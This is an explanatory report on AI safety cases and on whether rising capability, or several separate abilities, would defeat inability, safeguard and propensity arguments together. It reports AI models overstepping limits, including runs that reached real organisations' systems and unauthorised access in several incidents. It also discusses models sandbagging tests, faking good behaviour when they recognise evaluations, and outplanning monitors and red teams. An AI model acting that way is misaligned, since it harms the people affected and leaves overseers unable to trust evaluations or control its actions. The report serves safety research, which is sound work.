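# Whether one general capability or several separate ones would defeat the different arguments in an AI safety case

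## What is a safety case, and why might rising capability defeat all its arguments at once?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and carmakers, healthcare providers and others have since adopted it. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been trying to adapt it to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Typically, the developer would write the case before a major decision such as a release, an independent reviewer would check it, and a board or regulator would decide whether to go ahead.

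*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough"; in the paper's example, the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand or more people must stay below one in ten million. Arguments explain why the system meets the objective, and evidence supports the arguments. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model and how. The developer has the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

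A developer can offer several separate arguments for the same safety conclusion, and safety engineers call each one a leg. A common worry about AI is that a more capable model weakens every leg at once, in which case three legs are hardly better than one. Whether this happens depends on whether "capability" is one general ability or several separate ones.

### Three legs for one pathogen

Take a model that might help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Its developer could argue for releasing it in three ways:

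- **Inability leg:** the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. It does not know enough virology or laboratory practice to get an attacker past the hard steps.
- **Safeguard leg:** refusals, filters, monitoring and other measures would prevent the harm even if the model were able to cause it. The attacker's questions would meet a refusal, or a filter would block the answer.
- **Propensity leg:** the model would not try to cause the harm even if it could. It has no project of its own that involves a pathogen, and it would not quietly slip an attacker help.

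This grouping is close to the one in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. Control roughly matches the safeguard leg, and trustworthiness the propensity leg. The match is imperfect because *Safety Cases* counts resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) as trustworthiness, whereas this report counts refusals as safeguards. Deference means relying on the word of credible AI advisers. Someone must first show that the advisers are trustworthy, so deference is hardly an independent argument.

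The arguments need different evidence. For inability, testers list the ways an attacker might use the model, design simpler tasks that any such attack would require, and show that the model fails them even after extra training meant to make it succeed. For control, testers assume that users or models pursue their best available plan for causing a catastrophe, and try to show that the safeguards would stop it. For trustworthiness, evaluators test the model's behaviour in many situations and argue that it will stay the same after release. This last step is weak if the model is behaving well only until it gets a good opportunity to misbehave.

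Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely mostly on inability arguments at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and eventually on deference as models grow more powerful. Buhl and colleagues also thought early cases would rest on inability, but that it was unlikely to remain the main focus because improving systems will eventually cross dangerous thresholds. They added that the methods for supporting the other arguments were still immature, and that the stakes would be higher by the time anyone needed them.

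This has partly happened. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons, so it activated extra safeguards as a precaution. The inability argument lasted longer for expert users. In September 2026 the broadcaster WDBO reported Anthropic's view that its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that the evidence is no longer certain for current models.

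Anthropic still relies on an inability argument at an even higher threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* describes Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise behind a novel chemical or biological weapon. The wording of the threshold probably makes this argument easier to sustain. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company changed its test in 2026 from whether AI can "significantly help" attackers to whether it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The inability argument has therefore been failing one threshold at a time, and the capability level at which it fails depends partly on where the developer sets the threshold.

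Safety arguments can back one another up only if a developer relies on several at the same time, rather than replacing one with the next. Some developers now do rely on several, so it matters whether the arguments could fail together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses the danger that a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from those its developer intended) causes harm in high-stakes work. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely, and that mitigation of catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely" even if such misalignment occurs. These are an inability argument, a propensity argument and a safeguard argument, respectively.

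### What a second leg is worth

The value of another leg depends on how often it fails in the same circumstances as the existing legs. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) works through the arithmetic for safety-critical software. Suppose an argument rests on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and the safety claim counts as false whenever the assumption is. Suppose also that if the assumption is true, the evidence still leaves a 10% chance that the claim is wrong. The total doubt is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19, so the argument gives 81% confidence.

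We can add a second leg with the same figures and call the chance that both assumptions are false *r*. If we cautiously count two sound legs as no stronger than one, the doubt becomes *r* + 0.1 × (1 − *r*). If the assumptions fail independently, *r* is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and confidence rises to 89.1%. If they always fail together, *r* is 0.1 and confidence stays at 81%, the same as with one leg.

Bloomfield and Littlewood thought it unreasonable to simply claim independence. An engineer who finds that one assumption was wrong has learned that she understands the system less well than she thought, so she should trust the other assumption less too. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, gave a fairly plausible example in which a second leg cut the doubt to a third of its previous level. Their model also allowed odd cases in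 which an entirely supportive second leg reduced confidence. This problem is not specific to AI, since human misunderstanding can make two arguments about a reactor's control software dependent on each other even though that software never becomes more capable.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked the same question about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. They imagine ten techniques, each with a 0.1 probability of failing, where harm follows only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, it is 0.1, which is worse than relying on one technique that fails with probability 0.01. The independent and correlated cases differ by nine orders of magnitude, so we can't infer much about the risk from the number of techniques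 unless we know how correlated their failures are.

They then checked seven real or proposed techniques against seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. One of these is extreme or discontinuous growth in AI capability. Their table marks four of the seven techniques as vulnerable to it:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers;
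- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where another model supplies the ratings;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model;
- debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.

Capability growth is not listed as a failure mode for two of the seven techniques, representation engineering and iterated amplification. Representation engineering finds and edits the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a human breaks hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can learn. The remaining technique is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. The table lists its status as unclear, although the accompanying text describes capability growth as a failure mode for it. Capability growth therefore affects four or five of the seven techniques, while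 dangerous generalisation from alignment training affects six.

This failure mode also combines two different conditions. Human feedback stops working once a model is too capable for people to judge its answers, however slowly it became that capable. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are at risk mainly when one generation is so much more capable than the last that the older model cannot supervise the newer one. They might still work if models reached the same level of capability more gradually.

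Dung and Mai's analysis probably does not carry over very far to safety cases. They call it exploratory, and it rests on reasoning about the techniques rather than on observed failures. They also study ways of training or designing aligned systems, and set aside monitoring and safety evaluations, which the safeguard and inability legs rely on for much of their support. Most of the techniques they study would support the propensity leg, so overlap among them shows that this leg may be weaker than it looks, but not that the other two would fail too.

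### The common-cause claim

A common cause is a single condition that makes several arguments fail together. The strongest version of the claim that capability is such a cause treats it as one quantity that rises with each model generation. Each argument fails at some level of capability. At one level a model has enough knowledge to help make a pathogen, at another it can evade the filters and monitors, and at another it can hide bad aims from tests of its behaviour. On this view, a model above the highest of these levels defeats the whole safety case.

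If this picture is right, each of the three arguments fails at a fixed level of capability, though the developer may be unsure how capable the model is. Any capability high enough to defeat the most robust argument is also high enough to defeat the other two. The chance that all three fail is therefore the chance that the most robust one fails, and the other two do nothing to reduce it. The failures are perfectly correlated as a result of the setup.

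There are decent reasons to believe that rising capability could defeat all or most of a safety case's arguments at once. Buhl and colleagues warned that systems may change their behaviour to pass evaluations, and that safeguards may become less robust if systems try to subvert them. A model that recognises a test of its biological skills and underperforms on purpose would undermine the argument that it is unable to cause harm, using the same ability that undermines the other arguments. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own safety case that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and that its models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

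The common-cause claim concerns unnoticed failures, in which a developer still believes all three arguments when all three are false. Littlewood and Wright reserve the term "dangerous" failure for the acceptance of an untrue claim. By contrast, when Anthropic stopped relying on the inability argument for Claude Opus 4, it knew it had lost that argument and could put safeguards in its place.

Arguments in a safety case can also fail for reasons unrelated to capability. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with its models and rate them. A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging across about 133 million exchanges. A later review found no clearly concerning misuse. The same flag would have left a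 much weaker model just as unfiltered. Someone who holds the common-cause claim can reply that ordinary faults like this add to the shared one, which seems fair, but the safeguard argument still depends on more than capability.

### Four abilities instead of one

The objection to the common-cause claim is that different capabilities may defeat different arguments. If the inability argument depends mostly on what a model knows about biology, and the propensity argument on whether the model can recognise a test and plan around it, then a model might be far past the point where one argument fails and well short of the point where the other does. The objection assumes there are separate capability dimensions, meaning abilities on which models can differ or improve at least partly independently of their other abilities. Four such dimensions matter most here.

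- **Hazardous knowledge** is knowledge and skill that help cause mass harm, for example in biology, chemistry or computer attacks. In the running example it includes knowing why a laboratory procedure failed and how to fix it.
- **Instruction-following** is doing what a prompt or policy specifies, including its restrictions. A model that is good at it will keep to a rule against discussing a certain virus through a long conversation on neighbouring subjects.
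- **Situational awareness** is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. The part that consists in telling a test from real use is called evaluation awareness.
- **Strategic reasoning** is planning over many steps towards a goal while allowing for how others will respond. Getting a forbidden task past a monitor takes this, because the model has to anticipate what the monitor will flag.

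A model's capability profile is its level on each of these abilities. Improving some of them may not make the model more dangerous. For example, better instruction-following could strengthen the safeguard argument, at least where the model prioritizes the developer's restrictions over the attacker's requests.

A safety argument that relies on a model lacking one ability also needs a separate argument that harm requires that ability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises this issue about a claim that scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals the developer did not intend, cannot cause harm without situational awareness and stealth. The claim alone did not establish that every route to harm needs both. Engineers in other industries would first list the routes. If any route bypasses the ability, a low score on that ability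 provides little assurance of safety.

The common-cause claim gains support if the four abilities rise together, so that a model's score on one predicts its scores on the others, and if attempts to hold one down either fail or lower the others too. Models that are strong in some of these abilities and weak in others would count against it, as would one ability stalling while the others improve. Deliberately trying to limit one ability would provide especially good evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for relying on tests of the finished model and neglecting choices made during development, such as changes to training that limit what a model can do with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. If such changes work without weakening the other abilities, the developer has deliberately separated hazardous knowledge from the rest.

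Whether the arguments in a safety case fail together depends on more than whether capability scores are correlated. Scores can rise together because developers train for every ability at once, in which case the abilities are separable in principle, though no one is separating them. Separate abilities that all keep rising may also each become strong enough to defeat a different argument eventually. Separateness then provides time between the first argument's failure and the last, which is of much use only if someone notices the first failure.

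## Which capability does each argument depend on?

The abilities that matter to a safety argument depend on who is trying to cause harm. In misuse, it is a person who gets help from the model, while in scheming it is the model itself. A model that knows a lot of virology but cannot plan how to evade its overseers is a misuse risk and probably not much of a scheming risk, so an inability argument could fail for misuse and hold for scheming.

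### Inability to help an attacker

For misuse, the inability leg depends on hazardous knowledge, including the skill to apply it. A model might be able to describe an attack in general terms without being able to carry out any of it or coach someone through it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, sketch how a developer could test for this in the case of cyberattacks. They start from the claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and break it down in three steps:

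1. **From the objective to risk models.** A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, the AI helps a technical non-expert find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
2. **From risk models to proxy tasks.** Testers can't run the real attack, so they choose tasks that predict success at it. Here these are capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player must retrieve a hidden string from a target system. One set covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them.
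3. **From proxy tasks to evaluation.** Testers measure how the AI performs by itself, with some human oversight, or as an assistant to a person. The claim survives if the AI does not lift the non-expert to the apprentice's level.

Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest risk models, because an AI that can't enable a basic attack is unlikely to enable a sophisticated one. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that attacks can be ranked in a single order of difficulty. A model with uneven cyber skills could fail the tests for basic attacks and still help an expert who is stuck on one hard step. The common-cause claim similarly assumes that capability as a whole can be ranked on a single scale.

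Some of the cyber risk also can't be tested in advance, because nobody can write proxy tasks for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. For these attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the system offline, so even this inability case depends partly on safeguards. Goemans and colleagues give two reasons to doubt those safeguards: harm might occur before monitoring detects it, and developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product.

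### Inability to scheme

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, write the risk from scheming as a product of three probabilities:

P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it will)

They offer this as a way to organise the reasoning, and think that any actual numbers would very likely be badly calibrated.

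**P(can scheme)** depends on situational awareness and strategic reasoning. Balesni and colleagues say that, at minimum, a model given a goal and a strong incentive to scheme must realise that someone with opposing goals oversees it. It must then work out that it should play along, evade or disempower the overseer, or change the overseer's goals, and act accordingly. Noticing the overseer takes situational awareness, and choosing and carrying out a response takes strategic reasoning, neither of which requires knowledge of biology.

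It also matters whether the model can scheme without leaving a readable trace. Balesni and colleagues distinguish visible scheming reasoning, which a monitor can easily spot in the model's output, from obfuscated reasoning, which is disguised in the output, and hidden reasoning, which never appears in the output. Strategic reasoning may therefore be several abilities. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, separately assesses opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action.

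The propensity leg depends on a low **P(will scheme, given that it can)**. This probability depends mostly on the aims that training has given the model, and none of the four capability dimensions obviously raises it. Capability has more effect on whether anyone can measure it. Balesni and colleagues thought the science here was too immature for a safety case to rest mainly on this term, and would use it only as additional support.

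**P(unacceptable outcome, given that it will)** is low if the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, or if control measures would stop it. That ability includes hazardous knowledge, as well as skills that misuse tests typically leave out, such as sabotaging AI research or persuading a powerful person to take extreme action. Strategic reasoning matters here too, because this term assumes an adversary that is already planning.

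The three terms are multiplied together, but one change in a model can raise more than one of them. Suppose they are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, so the risk is 1%. If the next model is certainly able to scheme, the first term rises to 1, and the risk doubles to 2% if nothing else changes. If the same gain in strategic reasoning also raises the last term to 0.6, the risk is 6%.

This kind of harm can still happen when P(can scheme) is low. Balesni and colleagues point out that a malicious person could fine-tune a model (train it further) to sabotage code even if the model could never have come up with the plan itself.

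### Safeguards, and the two effects of instruction-following

The safeguard argument depends on how reliably the model keeps to its restrictions, how strong the outside measures are, and how skilled the attacker is.

When the attackers are human, only the model's reliability depends directly on its own capability. A filter on biology questions doesn't get weaker when the model behind it learns more biology, although a breach then does more damage. The attackers' skill matters a lot, and how strong the safeguards must be depends on which attackers the developer plans for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends protection against individuals and relatively small teams for models that could help make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For models that could help make novel kinds, it recommends protection against well-resourced groups too. A filter could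 therefore be strong enough to support a safety claim about known weapons but too weak to support one about novel weapons.

When the model is the attacker, its own strategic reasoning and computer skills determine how hard it is to contain. Developers would test the controls with a red team, a group whose job is to defeat them. The test is informative only if the red team is better at this than the model. Balesni and colleagues thought this plausible in 2024, since people can learn from failed attempts and know things about the company's security that the model does not. But they knew of no reliable way to show that the red team was better, and were unsure whether it could be for sufficiently capable systems.

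Better instruction-following can strengthen the safeguard argument, partly because the model can apply a restriction to requests that the developer never listed. But attackers also give the model instructions, and if it follows theirs over the developer's, better instruction-following makes it do the harmful task more completely and with fewer mistakes. The net effect depends on whose instructions the model prioritizes, and testing how well it follows harmless instructions doesn't measure that.

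A model can also cause harm without an attacker by pursuing a task too single-mindedly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed this and similar incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. If that diagnosis is right, a model can do damage without any hidden long-term aim, and a safety case that only rules out scheming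 would not cover this risk.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Situational awareness could also have helped in some of these cases, because a model that was better at telling a simulation from the real world might have stopped if it also cared about the difference.

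### A false argument and unreliable evidence

An argument can be false, or it can be true while the evidence for it is worthless. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three kinds of defeater, a term for a reason to doubt part of a safety case. Applied to the claim that a model can't help a novice make a pathogen, they look like this:

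- **Rebutting:** there is evidence that the claim is false. For example, the model coaches a novice through the hard steps.
- **Undermining:** the evidence is of poor quality. For example, the graders made errors in scoring the biology test.
- **Undercutting:** the evidence is accurate but does not support the claim. For example, the model really did score badly, but it was holding back.

A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test. Such a model may still be unable to make the pathogen when it tries its hardest, so sandbagging removes one of the developer's reasons to believe the inability argument without showing that the argument is false.

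A safety case fails dangerously only if its claim is false and the evidence doesn't reveal this. Different capabilities can cause these two problems. Hazardous knowledge makes the inability argument false, but a test will reveal that knowledge if the model tries its best. Recognising the test can allow the model to hide the knowledge, but wouldn't make the inability argument false on its own.

Most doubts about inability evidence have little to do with the model's awareness. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 simulated experts, all played by the small model GPT-4o mini, how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was to hold. The average was 19% for a scheming model getting past fine-tuning, and between 62% and 73% for the other seven, which include evaluators choosing convenient tasks under pressure and attackers having better data than the testers. The exact numbers are weak evidence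 because a small model produced them and models have improved a lot since, but the list still shows that a low score can mislead for mundane reasons.

### How recognising tests could mislead two arguments together

If the other abilities turn out to be separate, situational awareness is the best candidate for a common cause of the arguments' failure. Suppose a model recognises a biology test and deliberately answers badly, and also recognises a test of its behaviour and acts well. The developer concludes that the model could not cause the harm and would not try to, but both conclusions rest on behaviour the model chose because it recognised the tests. This could happen even if knowing biology and recognising tests were completely unrelated abilities.

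Barrett and colleagues give a formula that shows how much is lost. If *C* is the safety claim and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are two pieces of evidence, then

P(*C* | *E*₁ and *E*₂) / P(*C* | *E*₁) = P(*E*₂ | *C* and *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁)

The second piece of evidence helps most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose a developer is 80% confident that a model is safe after a reassuring biology test, and a safe model would certainly pass the behaviour test. If an unsafe model that passed the biology test would pass the behaviour test only 20% of the time, a pass raises confidence to 0.8 / 0.84, or about 95%. If it would pass 90% of the time because it recognises both tests, confidence rises only to 0.8 / 0.98, or about 82%.

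The argument needs three conditions to hold together.

**The model must detect both kinds of test.** A set of biology questions may be much easier to recognise than a realistic office task. Anthropic reported signs of evaluation awareness in some runs of its simulated deployments. It drew its main case studies from runs where the model did not mention being tested, but said this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. A later section covers measurements of how often models recognise tests.

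**The model must have a reason to act differently when tested.** A model can notice that it is in a test and still do its best. Goemans and colleagues give avoiding shutdown as an example of a reason to sandbag. Behaving well under observation probably requires a weaker motive, since training might have taught the model that good behaviour is rewarded when someone is checking. If so, propensity evidence is easier to spoil than inability evidence.

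The model must underperform by a believable amount, consistently across many tasks and repeated runs, without revealing the plan to a monitor, and then act differently in real use. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing a series of models at regular intervals of general capability and checking whether a larger model suddenly does worse than the trend predicts. A model needs strategic reasoning as well as situational awareness to get past such checks.

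Developers can also counter sandbagging by fine-tuning the model on examples of good performance at similar tasks, after which it should be very hard for the model to keep pretending that it can't do them. Goemans and colleagues thought a scheming model could not get around this without a sudden jump in capability, though the method can still miss abilities if the examples are worse than the model's own best approach. Fine-tuning can't expose bad aims in the same way, because a model that has them could also learn to behave well in tests. To rule out faked good behaviour, Balesni and colleagues would instead monitor the model's reasoning or examine its internal workings.

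The two kinds of evidence are also less closely linked for misuse. If a model hides its biological knowledge from testers, an attacker benefits only if the model then shares that knowledge with the attacker. Goemans and colleagues therefore consider sandbagging less relevant to a safety case that covers only misuse. Propensity evidence can mislead even when the model can't recognise tests. Balesni and colleagues note that a scheming model might mistake a test for a real opportunity and still hold back because it decides the risk of getting caught is too high.

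According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but in October 2026 they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Better test results alone can't settle this because either cause would produce them, so it is hard to tell whether a model would also behave well outside tests.

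Anthropic's safety arguments address this worry. Its 2025 pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 made three key claims, that the model was not very reliable on complex tasks, was weak at deception and lacked consistent dangerous goals, and considered whether deception could have distorted the evidence for each. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a separate claim that the model is unable to undermine the alignment assessment. The propensity argument therefore depends partly on an inability argument, and a model that gained this one ability would damage both.

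### Thresholds by domain

Developers' safety frameworks already divide dangerous capability into several kinds, though mostly by domain. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, effective from July 2026, has thresholds for known and for novel chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and for automated research and development. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in places such as California, also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

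A threshold for a single domain can combine several capability dimensions. A biology threshold, for example, combines the knowledge, practical judgement and perhaps long-term planning needed to help someone make a pathogen. A few entries come closer to describing dimensions. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems refers to a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", along with how much people rely on the system and what it can access. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI had added research categories for whether a model can conceal its capabilities, evade safeguards, replicate itself or prevent a shutdown.

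Developers have met these thresholds, or become unable to rule them out, at different times. Anthropic lost its inability argument for known biological weapons in 2025, with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement of November 10, 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The evaluation organisation METR had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July were past their early warning threshold.

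Crossing capability thresholds at different times is only weak evidence that the underlying abilities are separate. Some thresholds are harder to reach than others, so a single general ability would also cross them at different times as it improved. Stronger evidence would be a model that is ahead of another in biology but behind it in cybersecurity.

The table below shows how each of the four dimensions affects each leg, with separate rows for misuse and scheming where the effects differ. "False" means the ability can make the argument untrue, and "misleading" means it can make the evidence unreliable.

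| Leg | Hazardous knowledge | Instruction-following | Situational awareness | Strategic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability (misuse) | False | Little effect | Misleading, if the model sandbags | False for attacks that need long planning; also helps a model sandbag convincingly |
| Inability (scheming) | False, where the harm needs expertise | Little effect | False and misleading | False and misleading |
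| Safeguard (misuse) | Little effect on the safeguards, but a breach does more damage | Stronger if the developer's restrictions win; weaker if the attacker's request wins | Little effect | Little effect, unless attackers use AI to plan |
| Safeguard (scheming) | False, if the model has the computer skills to defeat controls | Stronger if the model keeps to its limits | Weaker, if the model knows what controls it faces | False; also misleading once the model outplans the red team |
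| Propensity | Little effect | Stronger if the model respects limits; weaker if it pursues a task at any cost | Misleading; may also prevent harm from mistaking real systems for a simulation | Misleading, if good behaviour is a tactic |

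## Do benchmark scores measure one capability or several?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers have run the same benchmarks on hundreds of models and found that a model that is good at one kind of task tends to be good at the others. In most large collections of scores, one dimension accounts for between half and three quarters of the variation among models. There is much less agreement about the rest. Some studies find no further dimension worth keeping, while one finds seven.

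### The statistics on a small example

The table below gives invented scores for six models on four tests. Each score is the percentage of tasks the model got right, and "office work" means jobs a model does on a computer over many steps.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Coding | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 27 | 27 | 13 |
| B | 25 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| C | 51 | 46 | 37 | 35 |
| D | 49 | 44 | 55 | 53 |
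| E | 69 | 70 | 54 | 40 |
| F | 68 | 57 | 77 | 63 |

The models further down the table score higher overall, but the gains are uneven. Model E scores 20 points higher than model D in biology and 26 points higher in chemistry, but 13 points lower in office work.

**Correlation** measures how closely two tests agree about the models. It runs from −1 to 1:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

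Here x and y are a model's scores on the two tests, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models. For biology and coding, the formula gives 820 / √(1456 × 1468) = 0.56. Biology and chemistry correlate at 0.95, and coding and office work at 0.93. Each science test correlates with each software test at 0.56. A rank correlation applies the same formula to the models' rankings, which helps when scores bunch up near 0% or 100%.

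**Principal component analysis** finds a few weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation as possible. It usually starts by rescaling every test to have a variance of 1, so four tests have a total variance of 4. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most between models, where the squared weights must add up to 1. In this table it gives all four tests nearly equal weight and has a variance of 3.06, or 77% of the total. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. It gives the science tests positive weights and the software tests negative weights, and has a variance of 0.82, or 21% of the total. A model's score on it shows whether the model is relatively stronger at science or software.

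Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, so an analyst then has to decide how many components to keep. A common method, called parallel analysis, is to generate many random tables of the same size and keep only the components with a larger variance than their random counterparts. In random tables with six models and four tests, the first component has an average variance of about 2.1 and the second a little over 1. The first component in the example exceeds its random average but the second doesn't, so parallel analysis would keep only the first.

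Yet the table was designed to contain two abilities. Adding more models with the same pattern wouldn't reveal the second one, because in a very large random table every component has a variance close to 1, which is still more than 0.82. But with eight science tests and eight software tests that correlate in the same way, the second component would have a variance of about 3 and pass easily, though it would still account for only about a fifth of the total. The number of abilities this method detects therefore depends partly on how many tests of each ability the collection includes.

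**Factor analysis** starts from an assumption about what produces the scores. Each score is a sum of the model's levels on some underlying factors, weighted by how strongly the test depends on each factor, plus a part unique to that test:

score = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + … + unique part

The weights are called loadings. Principal components combine the variation unique to each test with the variation that tests share, whereas factor analysis is designed to explain only the shared variation.

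If one factor were enough, the correlation between any two tests would equal the product of their loadings. The correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 in the example would require loadings of about 0.97, so biology and coding should correlate at about 0.94, but they correlate at 0.56. One factor therefore fits badly, even though the first component explains 77% of the variance and parallel analysis retained no others.

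Two factors fit the table's correlations well, but there is more than one way to describe them. We could say that models have a general ability plus a lean towards science or software, or that they have a science ability and a software ability, which correlate at about 0.6. Both descriptions reproduce the correlations equally well, so the choice between them is partly a matter of convenience.

### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

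Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, models single questions instead of total scores. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, give the standard formula:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, and α is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when α is 1 and 88% when α is 2. In the multidimensional version, each model has several abilities, and θ becomes a weighted sum of them with different weights for each question, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. That may be reasonable for exam questions, but it describes scheming poorly,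 because skill at planning is of little use to a model that doesn't realise anyone oversees it.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the same curve to whole benchmarks. Each model gets one capability number, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. It is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated score from the research organisation Epoch AI.

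The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible combinations were missing. A single number for each model still accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on an average benchmark with more than 25 results. It also predicted 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate.

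Ho and colleagues summarized each model's capabilities with a single number for simplicity, and said that capabilities "of course" can't really be captured by one. Its prediction errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. This number is a useful summary, but its existence isn't evidence that models have only one ability, because the method would produce one number per model in any case.

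### What the studies found

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, an early attempt to count these abilities, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors. They interpreted these as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling, or predicting the next piece of text (31%), and reasoning (17%). The correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. Models that had gone through instruction tuning, which is extra training on following instructions, tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, so the tuning may have improved one ability and weakened the other. But 29 models are very few for an analysis of 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly.

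A much larger sample gave a much stronger general factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website that hosts openly available models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, whereas the average is 0.45 to 0.50 among people who take a range of mental tests. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 50% for people.

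As in the invented example, parallel analysis pointed to one dimension, but a model with only one factor fitted badly. Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, but found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading.

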